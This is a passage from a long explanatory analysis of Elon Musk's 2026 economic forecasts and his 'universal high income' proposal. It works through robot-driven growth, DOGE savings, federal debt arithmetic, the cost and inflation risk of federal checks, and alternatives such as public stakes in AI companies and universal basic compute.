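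The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so 10 percent growth means about $3 trillion of extra output. If each robot adds $100,000 a year, which is generous for an early model, a factory that makes a million robots a year adds $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent. Reaching 10 percent with robots alone would take around 30 million new robots every year. Musk told Patel that the current version of Optimus was suitable for about a million a year and that he would want the next version before making 10 million.

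He also warned that production would start very slowly, because Tesla has to design almost every part itself. He said he sets deadlines that he thinks he has a 50 percent chance of meeting. According to Fortune (2026), he had promised low-volume production of Optimus by 2025. In 2017 he aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, and Tesla reached that rate the following summer. A half-year delay would matter little to a forecast for 2040, but it would be as long as the whole gap between Musk's earliest and latest dates for double-digit growth.

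Software might speed things up. thezvi points out that an AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer could also steer a robot by remote control, as if playing a video game. That would improve the robot's intelligence, but not its hands or the number of robots available.

Without many robots, even perfect software has a limited effect. Suppose everything people buy takes equal amounts of desk work and physical work, so that the design, permits and accounts for a house take as long as its construction. If AI did all the desk work for free and every office worker learned to build, the country could finish twice as many houses. Doubling output over ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, after which growth stops. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the essential tasks that are hardest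 to improve can hold back the whole economy, however good it gets at the rest.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates, that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. The estimate is low because he expected companies to find AI profitable for less than 5 percent of tasks. AI has improved so much since then that it looks far too low. But his basic method, multiplying the size of an activity by the saving, is still useful for judging scale. If AI did all the world's customer service for a tenth of the cost, the saving would be about 0.9 percent of world output. Output would rise by that much only once, and only if the former staff produced something else. Growth of 10 percent would require about 11 savings of that size every year.

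Double-digit growth by June 2027 is very unlikely because there won't be nearly enough robots. It becomes a real possibility in the 2030s if robots are by then cheap, durable and able to build one another.

### DOGE as a way to buy time

Patel asked why Musk had bothered with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's effort to cut federal spending, if the economy was about to grow so quickly. Musk, who led DOGE until May 2025, said that waste and fraud were bad in themselves, but that he had also hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" until AI and robots arrived. He said that interest on the national debt already exceeded the military budget and that, besides AI and robots, "nothing else will solve the national debt."

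He admitted that the cuts were much harder than he expected. Whenever DOGE stopped a payment, he said, the recipients came up with a sympathetic story, and the government responds to whoever complains. Fortune adds that many of the staffing cuts removed essential employees whom agencies then had to rehire.

Musk put fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars a year and cited the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. He was quoting the top of the office's 2024 estimate, which ranged from $233 billion to $521 billion. Patel countered with an inspector general's report that put the problem in Social Security at about $10 billion a year. Musk then assumed that the government, which spends $7.5 trillion a year, can't be more than 90 percent efficient, and concluded that at least $750 billion must be waste or fraud.

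The one specific saving he described came from a rule that every Treasury payment must carry a code showing which appropriation funds it. He thought this would "probably" save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. The rule is sensible, but a payment without a code may still be legitimate, so the number of such payments doesn't show how much the rule will save.

"Bankruptcy" is also a loose term for what might go wrong. Fortune notes that an outright default is less likely because the United States borrows in its own currency, the Fed can buy government bonds and foreign demand for dollars keeps borrowing costs down. Such a government can still end up with high inflation or sudden tax increases. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a nonpartisan group that campaigns for lower deficits, warned in January 2026 that the country was heading towards one or more of six types of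 fiscal crisis. It called some form of crisis "almost inevitable" without a change of course but said that nobody could know when it would happen. Musk's worry about the debt is therefore fairly conventional, but his certainty that only AI can help is unusual.

### What growth and falling prices do to the debt

The debt stood at $38.5 trillion at the time of the interview, but that includes money the government owes to itself, such as the bonds in the Social Security and federal retirement trust funds. Economists usually look at the debt that the public holds, which is about as large as a year's gross domestic product (GDP), and ask whether it is growing faster than the economy. They use this formula:

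next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + nominal growth) + primary deficit

Nominal growth includes changes in prices, and the primary deficit is spending other than interest, minus revenue, as a percentage of GDP. The American figures are close to debt of 100 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 3.4 percent and a primary deficit of 3 percent. With those values and nominal growth of 4 percent, debt after a year would be 100 × 1.034 ÷ 1.04 + 3, or about 102 percent of GDP.

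The results look very different if Musk is right about growth, and different again if he is also right about prices:

| Real growth | Prices | Nominal growth | Interest rate | Debt after 1 year | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Up 2% | 4% | 3.4% | 102% | 124% |
| 10% | Steady | 10% | 3.4% | 97% | 77% |
| 10% | Down 4.5% | 5% | 3.4% | 101% | 114% |
| 10% | Down 8% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 105% | 157% |
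| 10% | Down 8% | 1.2% | 0% | 102% | 117% |
| 10% | Steady | 10% | 8% | 101% | 111% |

If prices stay steady, growth of 10 percent a year eases the debt burden, as Musk says it will, and the debt shrinks by almost a quarter relative to the economy in ten years. But if prices fall by 8 percent a year, the same growth leaves the debt larger relative to the economy than it would have been without AI. The government owes a fixed number of dollars, and the economy's income in dollars barely grows even though it produces far more goods.

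In this example, nominal growth has to be about 6.6 percent to keep the ratio at 100 percent. If real growth is 10 percent, prices can fall by only about 3 percent a year before the debt starts to grow faster than the economy. The deflation Musk predicts could therefore cancel the debt relief he expects from growth. He made both predictions in the same conversation with Kamath.

Musk might reply that interest rates would fall, since he agreed with Kamath that they would probably go to zero. That would help a lot. With zero interest and prices falling by 4.5 percent a year, the debt ratio would drop to about 98 percent after a year, though it would still rise if prices fell by 8 percent. The relief would also come slowly, because the interest on most government bonds is fixed until they mature. If the boom pushed interest rates up instead, as some Fed officials expect, the debt could keep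 growing relative to the economy even with steady prices.

Ordinary inflation, by contrast, helps the government. According to Market Realist, real output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and output in current dollars grew at 8.2 percent, so nearly half of the growth came from higher prices. A full year at that pace would reduce the ratio to about 99 percent. Inflation can't keep helping indefinitely, since lenders who expect it demand higher interest. Still, Musk's debt forecast has the best chance of coming true if the Fed prevents the deflation he predicts. With 10 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation, the ratio would fall to about 95 percent in one year.

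The formula can also be used to judge DOGE. A saving of $150 billion a year, the middle of Musk's range for the payment codes, is about 0.5 percent of GDP and would have slowed the rise in the ratio from 2.4 percentage points a year to 1.9. If $750 billion of waste existed and Congress could eliminate all of it, the ratio would stop rising without any help from AI. Tax increases of the same size would have the same effect. Musk's claim that nothing but AI can solve the debt is in effect a prediction about what politicians will do, and he may well be right.

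### What AI might do to the deficit itself

The table assumes that the primary deficit stays at 3 percent of GDP, but AI could change that too. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projected that debt held by the public would reach about 120 percent of GDP by 2036, close to the first row of the table. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (2024), the CBO stressed how uncertain the effects of AI were. Faster growth would raise more tax revenue, but the amount would depend on how AI changed wages and profits.

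This is a serious problem for Musk's forecast because the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on pay. Suppose AI shifts a fifth of GDP from wages taxed at 25 percent to profits taxed at 15 percent. The government would lose revenue worth 2 percent of GDP, raising the primary deficit from 3 to 5 percent. Even with 10 percent growth and steady prices, the debt ratio would fall only to 99 percent after a year instead of 97. Congress could avoid this revenue loss by taxing profits more heavily.

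AI could raise or lower government spending. Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and Eric So studied its effects through health in *The Fiscal Frontier* (2024). AI could make medical care cheaper, which would save the government a lot of money on Medicare, the health program for older Americans. It could also help people live longer, so they would collect pensions and need care for more years. Falling prices would also raise the real cost of pensions, because Social Security increases benefits when prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall.

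This leaves out the payments Musk wants the government to make. If machines took most jobs, checks large enough to replace lost wages would add far more to the deficit than any change in health costs, unless new taxes paid for them.

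## April 2026: the proposal for federal checks and what it would cost

On April 17, 2026 (Eastern time), two months after the Dwarkesh interview, Musk went from forecasting a high income to proposing one. He wrote on X that a "Universal HIGH INCOME", which Washington would pay by check, was the best answer to job losses from AI. Prices would not rise, he argued, because the output of AI and robots would grow much faster than the money supply.

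Musk pinned the post to his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that it had more than 32 million views within hours. Some replies date the post to April 16 because it was still Thursday evening in Texas and New Orleans.

Within days Musk went from presenting the checks as harmless to calling them necessary. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* quotes him as writing that if machines raise output, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation." He presumably meant deflation, since disinflation is only a slowdown in inflation. If the purpose of the checks is to stop prices from falling, their size should depend on how far prices would otherwise fall, which may have little to do with how much an unemployed person needs.

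### What Musk left open

Musk gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable when he repeated the idea to The Economist in July, as *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) points out. His April post left out the same details and didn't mention existing benefits.

Musk came closest to naming an amount in an exchange about penthouses. Users asked how everyone could afford one, and he stood by his claim, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*.

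News reports disagreed about who would get the money. eWeek described recurring checks for every citizen, while The Washington Times described payments to Americans whom AI had displaced. The word "universal" supports eWeek's reading, but the post presents the checks as a remedy for unemployment. Paying only displaced workers would cost far less. If AI put 10 million people out of work, paying each of them $60,000 a year would cost $600 billion, less than 4 percent of the cost of paying every adult that much.

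A payment limited to workers displaced by AI would require someone to decide whether a copywriter, for example, lost her job to AI or to a bad year at the agency. In *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026), the economist Ioana Marinescu raises a related problem with unemployment insurance, which requires a record of previous work that a graduate who never got a first job doesn't have. A universal payment would reach that graduate automatically.

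The net cost could depend a good deal on whether the checks replaced existing benefits. *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (Harring, 2026) reports that Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion in fiscal 2026 and Medicare almost $1.1 trillion. If $12,000 checks replaced Social Security, the saving would cover about half their cost, but the average retiree, who now gets roughly $2,000 a month, would lose half of that. Checks of $60,000 could replace Social Security without hurting many people, but the saving would cover only a tenth of their cost. Replacing Medicare would be riskier, since an 80-year-old with cancer can easily need more than $60,000 of care in a year.

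### The price of two checks

*Trump wants to send Americans money* (Barrow, Mascaro and Boak, 2026) puts the number of adults in the United States at about 270 million. A check of $12,000 a year would match what OpenResearch paid in Texas and Illinois, and is less than the official poverty line for a person living alone. A check of $60,000 a year is close to what a typical full-time worker earns, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a high income.

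For scale, the federal deficit in fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lawder's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026) puts that at 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Federal spending was $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), or about $7.4 trillion for a full year at the same pace. Subtracting the deficit leaves revenue of about $5.4 trillion. M2 was a little over $22 trillion at the end of 2025 and, if it kept growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, is now around $23 trillion.

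| | $12,000 per adult | $60,000 per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $3.2 trillion | $16.2 trillion |
| Compared with GDP | 10% | 50% |
| Compared with federal spending | 44% | 219% |
| Compared with federal revenue | 60% | 300% |
| Compared with M2 | 14% | 70% |

These costs cover adults only. Paying half as much for each of the country's roughly 70 million children would add about 13 percent.

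Sixteen trillion dollars is also close to what all American employers pay in wages and benefits, so the larger check would cost about as much as the pay it is meant to replace. Whether the country could afford it depends mostly on whether the checks replace wages or add to them.

### Taxes

A flat tax of about 10 percent on all income would pay for the $12,000 checks, if people earned as much as before and the tax reached every dollar of GDP. A cashier earning $30,000 would pay $3,000 and get $12,000, a net gain of $9,000. A dentist earning $300,000 would pay $30,000 and get the same check, a net loss of $18,000. Anyone earning about $119,000 would break even. Because much of the $3.2 trillion would go back to the households that paid it, the amount redistributed would be far smaller.

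Supporters of basic income prefer to count only this net cost. Widerquist says a study he wrote with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. At today's GDP, that is about $860 billion. Widerquist welcomes Musk's call for a high payment, which he considers a generous basic income under a new name. But he faults Musk for not saying that the richest 1, 10 or 20 percent should pay more tax.

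Funding the $60,000 checks would require a 50 percent flat tax on top of existing taxes. A nurse earning $60,000 would keep less than $30,000 of her pay, and she would get the $60,000 check whether she worked or not. If many people like her quit, the tax would raise less and the rate would have to rise further. Losing those workers would be ruinous with today's technology, because hospitals can't run without nurses.

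Full automation would change that. If machines did all the work and output stayed the same, the owners of the machines would keep the money that now goes to wages. Taxing that money away would fund checks of about $60,000 and leave the owners roughly as well off as when they paid wages, apart from the cost of the machines. If output also grew, everyone could gain. The tax would be heavy, but nobody would have to quit a necessary job because of it.

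Mish, the economics blogger, thinks the idea fails here. In his 2025 MishTalk post *Elon Musk Backs Universal High Income Fearing AI Will Take Every Job*, he asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, who would pay taxes if nobody worked. Grok suggested, among other things, that companies such as Tesla and xAI pay part of their gains into a public fund. Mish called this circular, because the companies' customers would be spending money that came from the companies.

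It is circular, as any economy is. Employers now pay wages to workers, who spend them on what employers sell. Suppose robots make $100 worth of goods. If the government takes $50 from the owners and gives it to everyone else, those people can buy half of the goods, and the owners can consume or invest the other half. The sales bring in $100 again, and the government can repeat the tax the next year. Taxing profits doesn't require any workers. Mish's question is harder to answer for the present tax system, which relies heavily on wages, and for taxing owners who can move their profits abroad.

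Winning political support for the proposal may be harder than making the budget add up. Jay Zigmont, founder of the financial firm Childfree Trust, says in *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'* (Davis, 2026) that a universal income would need much higher taxes and that "no one seems in a rush to do that."

### Borrowing

The government could instead borrow the money, but it already borrows a lot. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Maya MacGuineas, head of the CRFB, as saying that in fiscal 2026 the debt held by the public grew larger than the economy. The smaller checks would raise the deficit from about $2 trillion to more than $5 trillion, or 16 percent of GDP, and the larger ones to about $18 trillion.

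Rapid growth would make this debt easier to carry. The table below shows the debt after ten years of payments fixed in dollars. It uses the same debt formula and starting values as the February forecasts: debt of 100 percent of GDP, interest of 3.4 percent and a primary deficit of 3 percent before the checks.

| Yearly growth of GDP in current dollars | No checks | $12,000 checks | $60,000 checks |
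|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 124% of GDP | 203% | 522% |
| 10% | 77% | 122% | 304% |
| 18% | 44% | 67% | 157% |

If GDP grew by 10 percent a year in current dollars, the government could borrow the full cost of the smaller checks and end up with about as much debt, relative to the economy, as it would with ordinary growth and no checks. At 18 percent, the final growth rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the debt ratio would fall despite the smaller checks. The larger checks would push it up sharply in every case. But the deflation Musk predicts would slow growth in current dollars, moving the country towards the top row.

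The table understates the cost of borrowing because it holds interest at 3.4 percent. Lenders would surely want a higher rate from a government that borrowed 16 percent of GDP a year. Harring reports that in October 2026, even without the checks, yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasury bonds reached their highest level in 24 years.

Checks funded by borrowing can also cause inflation without adding much to the money supply. A pension fund that buys a bond might have left the money idle, while a family that gets a check is likely to spend it, so money changes hands more often. When President Trump proposed one-time checks of $5,000 in September, Irwin (2026) warned in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* that borrowing roughly a trillion dollars to send to households could overheat the economy. Those checks would have cost about $1.35 trillion once, while checks of $12,000 a year would cost more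 than twice that much every year.

### Newly created money

Musk's no-inflation claim is about newly created money, because he compares the growth of output with the growth of the money supply. In practice, Congress would approve the checks, the Treasury would sell bonds to pay for them, and the Fed would buy the bonds with money it created. When people deposited their checks, M2 would rise by the full cost. The government would still bear some expense, since the Fed pays interest on the balances that banks hold with it.

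If the velocity of money is steady, prices stay level only when output grows as fast as the money supply. The $12,000 checks would add $3.2 trillion to a money supply of $23 trillion, so output would have to grow 14 percent in the first year. The $60,000 checks would require 70 percent growth. Both figures assume that banks create no additional money through lending. If bank lending kept adding 4 to 5 percent a year, output would have to grow nearly 19 percent for the smaller checks and about 75 percent for the larger ones.

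The economy could easily absorb a payment of $1,000 a year, which would add $270 billion and require growth of only 1.2 percent. But even the $12,000 payment would require faster growth than China averaged during its long boom. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At either rate, ordinary bank lending would already create all the new money the economy could absorb.

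The sum looks much better in the richer economy Musk expects. He has said that Optimus could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100, Miami Herald reports. If prices and velocity held steady while the economy grew, the money supply would grow along with it, and a check of the same size would become a smaller addition:

| Size of the economy | M2 | Growth needed for $12,000 checks | Growth needed for $60,000 checks |
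|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $23 trillion | 14% | 70% |
| 3 times today's | $69 trillion | 4.7% | 23% |
| 5 times today's | $115 trillion | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10 times today's | $230 trillion | 1.4% | 7% |

If the economy were ten times as large, the government could create the money for $60,000 checks without causing inflation, as long as output kept growing by 7 percent a year and banks created no additional money. Musk's claim is therefore coherent if it describes a distant future. The economy would take about 24 years to grow tenfold at 10 percent a year, and about 14 years at 18 percent.

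By then, though, $60,000 might no longer count as a high income. GDP per adult would be about $1.2 million, and the check would be a twentieth of that. If the checks grew with the economy to stay at half of GDP, output would have to grow by 70 percent a year indefinitely. New money can pay for a comfortable life by today's standards once the economy is much richer, but it can't give everyone a large share of what the machines produce.

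Falling prices don't remove the growth requirement. If output rose fivefold while the money supply stayed at $23 trillion, prices would drop by 80 percent, and $12,000 would buy what $60,000 buys now. Creating that $12,000 for every adult would still add 14 percent to the money supply, which would require the same growth as $60,000 checks in an economy five times as large with steady prices.

A government could also use Musk's rule to work out how much it can safely pay. If output grew by 10 percent, M2 could grow by $2.3 trillion, or about $8,500 per adult. If bank lending continued as usual, only about $4,700 of that would be left for the checks. An accountant who has lost an $80,000 salary needs far more, and the rest would have to come from taxes or borrowing.

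The pandemic gives some idea of what happens when money grows much faster than output. M2 rose by more than 40 percent between February 2020 and March 2022, while inflation went from 2.3 to 8.5 percent, according to Fortune (2023). Two years of $12,000 checks paid for with newly created money would add about 28 percent to M2, or nearly 40 percent together with normal lending. Broken supply chains and expensive fuel also pushed up prices during the pandemic, so the checks might cause less inflation than that, but the experience of 2022 makes it unsafe to assume they would cause none.

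### Rents, land and hospital bills

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied on X that Musk was "so wrong on this." He denied that AI would produce enough to prevent inflation and said a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it," Fox Business reports. He is largely right about $60,000 checks in today's economy, though high inflation would be more likely than default. But "any government" is too broad, because a country could pay for modest checks with taxes now, and for much larger ones if machines did most of the work.

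The economist Peter Earle objects in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that issuing money creates no income and only redistributes claims on what the economy produces. He also thinks a single ratio of output to money is misleading, because new money reaches some markets before others and AI won't make everything cheaper. AI could slash the cost of software or shipping, he writes, but it won't make land in Tokyo or Manhattan more abundant. He adds that if governments hold interest rates down by creating money, companies may start projects that fail once credit tightens.

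Earle doesn't show that Musk is wrong about average prices. Prices could be flat overall while software gets cheaper and rent soars, and cheaper software wouldn't help tenants much with the rent. Mariano Torres, an economist at Adelphi University, makes a similar point to Davis about housing and health care. Both take up much of a family's budget, and their supply can't easily expand, so extra income pushes up their prices. Davis adds that typical home prices rose 38 percent in two years during the pandemic, from $317,100 to $437,700. The checks weren't the only cause, since mortgages were unusually cheap and many people wanted more space to work at home. Still, the increase shows how quickly house prices can rise when buyers have more to spend and builders can't keep up.

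Ibrahima Dramé is more sympathetic in *What Would Henry George Say?* (2026). He accepts Musk's argument for goods that producers can quickly make more of, but not for land, whose supply is fixed. He doesn't think the fixed supply of land defeats the case for cash payments. He points to Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who proposed paying every citizen a dividend from rising land values. If checks allowed a Boston landlord to charge $300 a month more for the same apartment, a tax on the value of the site could recover much of the increase and help pay for the next round of checks. The landlord couldn't avoid the tax by reducing the supply of land. A land tax is a better answer to the housing problem than waiting for robots, and it would work at any level of automation.

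Even tax-funded checks could raise prices somewhat, because the people who gain from them tend to spend more of their income than the people who pay for them. Widerquist therefore wants taxes that discourage spending by the wealthy. He also doesn't think a government can rely on AI to hold down prices year after year.

### If the jobs go first

Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive* reports that in late 2025 Musk guessed output growth was still about three years from overtaking money growth. By his own rule, checks funded with newly created money would cause inflation if they started before about the end of 2028. The April post gives no start date, and companies can lay people off before then.

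A temporary program for displaced workers could fill the gap. If a tenth of the American workforce of about 170 million lost their jobs, paying each of them $60,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion, or 3 percent of GDP. Taxes could cover that without extra output from robots. But a person who found a new job would lose the payment, and in Barcelona a benefit that shrank as families earned more had a strong negative effect on work.

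Reason argues that any generous payment during this period would be a mistake, because it would pay people not to work just when they should be looking for new jobs, and so cause the joblessness it was meant to relieve. It gives the example of translators. When the journalist Timothy Lee looked at translation in 2023, AI had cut prices and people were buying more of it. Some translators had moved into legal or medical work, some used AI to get more done, and others had left the trade.

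The trial in Texas and Illinois supports a mild version of Reason's objection. Payments of $12,000 a year reduced labor market participation by about four percentage points, which is a real drop but not mass idleness. A permanent $60,000 a year would probably have a much larger effect. Reason's argument also assumes that displaced workers can find other work. A large permanent income may harm a translator who could find a decent new job within a year. But withholding the check won't create a job for her if AI does every available job better and more cheaply.

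Sanyal and Arie Brish, a professor at St. Edward's University, share Reason's expectation that new jobs will appear. Brish told Davis that Amazon laid off about 14,000 people in 2025 but increased its total workforce by around 30,000 while operating about a million warehouse robots. A growing company can hire people while adding robots, but its headcount is weak evidence about jobs at the competitors it takes customers from.

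Widerquist supports a basic income but rejects Musk's premise that mass unemployment is the reason for one. He says unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s despite decades of automation, so the main problems are low wages, inequality and insecure work. He wants a basic income now to address those problems, whether or not robots ever take all the jobs.

### Who would control the checks

The Treasury can't send money to everyone without approval from Congress, which controls federal spending. Barrow and colleagues report that Trump had earlier promised payments of $2,000 or more from tariff revenue and from DOGE savings, and that neither arrived. Members of both parties scorned his $5,000 proposal, although at least one Republican senator offered to write the bill. Yearly payments of more than twice that amount would be much harder to get through Congress.

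Some who replied to Musk were more worried that such a program would succeed. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins told him it was "one of the worst ideas you've ever had" because it would give the federal government too much power over ordinary people, according to The Washington Times. Richard Heart, an influencer, said officials might withhold payments for political reasons. This would be a serious concern in a fully automated economy, where the check might be a person's only income, whereas today someone who loses a benefit can look for a job. Firm legal rights to the payment would help, as would having savings or property.

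Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president in 2020 on a basic income, thought AI would clearly end up funding a universal income and wanted to make that happen "ASAP". But Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* quotes Scott Santens, who also campaigns for basic income, calling Musk's post "a marketing tactic" meant to calm people whose jobs AI might take. The promise of a high income does serve Musk's interests in that way, though he had been predicting payments of some kind since 2016, when Tesla had no robot to sell.

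### Did Musk reverse himself?

Musk's critics found it odd that, after leading DOGE, he now wanted the government to send everyone money. *Will AI Make Us Wonderfully Prosperous?* (2026) recalls that he set out to cut $2 trillion from the federal budget and concludes that he is "not always consistent." The smaller checks would cost 1.6 times the cuts he sought, and the larger ones about eight times.

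Musk's support for spending cuts and his proposal for federal checks can be reconciled. In an earlier X post, which The Western Journal quotes, he blamed inflation on "government overspending, which increases the amount of money faster" than output. By that reasoning, the government should cut deficits that create money when output barely grows, because they raise prices. The April post applies the same rule to an economy in which output soars, where the government can create much more money without inflation. Musk also told Patel in February that he had wanted DOGE to buy time until AI and robots arrived, so he can present the cuts and the checks as two stages of one plan.

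Musk had also shown some interest in payments during the DOGE period. Barrington recalls that in February 2025 Trump said he was considering giving Americans 20 percent of DOGE's savings. Supporters hoped for up to $5,000 per taxpaying household, a figure that depended on DOGE saving the full $2 trillion. Musk said he would check with the president. The plan never became law. Barrington reports that the Government Accountability Office later couldn't verify the claimed savings for 96 percent of the grants it examined.

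The defense works only if the payments start after the growth does. If the government began sending every adult $12,000 in newly created money in 2026, it would be doing what Musk blamed for inflation, on a larger scale than the deficits he wanted DOGE to cut. Musk also learned at DOGE how hard it is to stop a payment once people receive it. Universal checks would go to 270 million people, and if the promised growth didn't come, Congress would have to end the payments to all of them.

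## June to October 2026: direct payments, public ownership or shares

In June 2026, Musk argued that payments from the Treasury would be better than government ownership of AI companies, which several politicians wanted. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had proposed that the government take half of each major AI company, a portfolio worth $7 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's own xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. By June 21, Vice President JD Vance was also arguing for a national fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Musk's argument applies to all these plans, and it isn't certain which one prompted it.

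Vance's reasoning is an argument against Musk's checks. He said that taxing the rich to give to the poor only makes the poor dependent on the rich, and that workers should own a share and have a seat at the table, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *美国副总统万斯主张以主权财富基金入股AI企业* (2026). A family that lives on checks funded by a tax on robot owners needs Congress to keep the tax every year, even if the owners lobby hard against it.

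Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes the wider debate. Supporters of public stakes say that taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and should share in the profits. Critics reply that a government that owns part of OpenAI would profit from a company it regulates and have a reason to favor it over smaller rivals. This serious objection to public ownership doesn't apply to sending people checks.

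Musk also had a financial interest in the outcome. Half of xAI would be worth $125 billion at the price SpaceX put on it in February, while checks funded with newly created money would not require him to give up any shares.

### Trusting the government with checks and little else

Musk had told Diamandis in January that issuing money was the one thing governments could do about AI, and there is some sense in this. Sending everyone the same amount takes far less judgment than owning shares, which requires officials to decide how to vote them, when to sell and whether to rescue a company in trouble. It also leaves less room for fraud, since nobody has to fake a disability to qualify, though people could still collect for a dead relative.

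Musk trusts the government to send the payments, but his plan also requires it to decide how large they should be, which is the kind of decision he usually says it gets wrong. Under his own rule about prices, Congress would have to match newly created money to the growth of output each year. If it paid too much, it would cause the inflation he blames on government overspending, and if it paid too little, people without wages would not have enough money. Holding shares in a fund and paying out a fixed percentage is arguably easier.

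### Whether money can stop mattering

Diamandis posted a clip of a new conversation with Musk on June 11, the day before SpaceX's stock market listing made Musk a trillionaire. In it, Musk said that AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans", and that money would eventually stop being relevant. Diamandis asked whether money was losing its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much," according to Rogelberg.

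He went further in July, telling Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, that money wouldn't matter by 2036. "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services," he said, as Lichtenberg reports. He reasoned that nobody would need money to get goods and services if machines made more of both than anyone could use. He had made a related argument to Kamath in November, describing money as a "database for labor allocation". On that view, people learn from wages which work needs doing, so an economy without workers doesn't need wages.

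Some goods could become free in this way. Restaurants give away tap water because charging for it would be more trouble than it's worth, and they might one day do the same with bread. But people would still want more even if Musk's growth forecasts came true. The United States produces about $94,000 a year per person. If robots raised output tenfold, the low end of his range, that would be $940,000, and Americans who make that much today still care about money. A hundredfold increase would satisfy more of their wants, but there still wouldn't be enough beachfront land for everyone.

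The argument about labor leaves out much of what prices do. Suppose a town has 1,000 robots that cost nothing to run. Some residents want a hospital, some want a stadium and most want a bigger house. The robots can't build everything at once, so somebody has to decide what they build first. Prices are one way to decide. Without them, the town could hold a vote, use a waiting list or leave the choice to whoever owns the robots.

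If money did disappear, ownership would matter more. Musk told Diamandis that his fortune isn't in a bank account but "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built." He could lose every dollar and still decide what those companies' machines do. Rogelberg notes that Musk's vision draws on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. They describe a society of plenty with superintelligent machines, which has no shareholders as well as no money.

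The claim also limits the case for a universal high income. People need the payments only as long as they need money to buy things, so if Musk is right about 2036, governments would be setting up an enormous program that would be needed for less than ten years. If he is wrong about the date, how to fund the payments and who owns the machines are long-term questions.

### Cash, compute or a public fund

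Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was one of the best-known supporters of basic income and helped fund the trial in Texas and Illinois. In spring 2026 he told The Atlantic that he had lost some of his faith in it. According to Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, he said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" and that he now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

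Under universal basic compute, an idea Altman floated in 2024, everyone would get a slice of the computing power that runs AI and could use it, sell it or give it away. A retired teacher who doesn't need an AI to work for her could rent her slice to a drug company. But her income would depend on the rental price of computing power, which falls as companies build more chips. If the price dropped by 90 percent, she would have to rent out ten times as much computing power to earn the same income. A fixed share of all computing power would protect her better than a fixed amount, because her slice would grow as companies built more.

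Weeks objects that private schemes like this could make citizens dependent on corporations, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead. The risk is greatest if people can spend their compute only with the company that issued it, like miners paid in credit at the company store. A legal right to sell the compute to anyone would remove much of that risk.

Altman's other proposal is a public wealth fund. OpenAI outlined one in April 2026, and Tech Times reports that Altman had first pitched the idea to the Trump administration early in 2025. In the version under discussion in June 2026, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, so taxpayers wouldn't have to buy them, and the fund could pass on gains to citizens. Sanders's plan would create the same kind of fund on a much larger scale and make contributions compulsory. Under a donation plan, companies can refuse, and Anthropic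 wasn't discussing a stake with the administration.

In an essay quoted in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor on a large scale, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He suggests paying for something like a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

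A company owes tax on its profits every year, but shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell shares for more than they cost. Rich shareholders can put off selling for decades by borrowing against their shares. For example, a higher capital gains rate might not affect Musk's unsold SpaceX stock for years.

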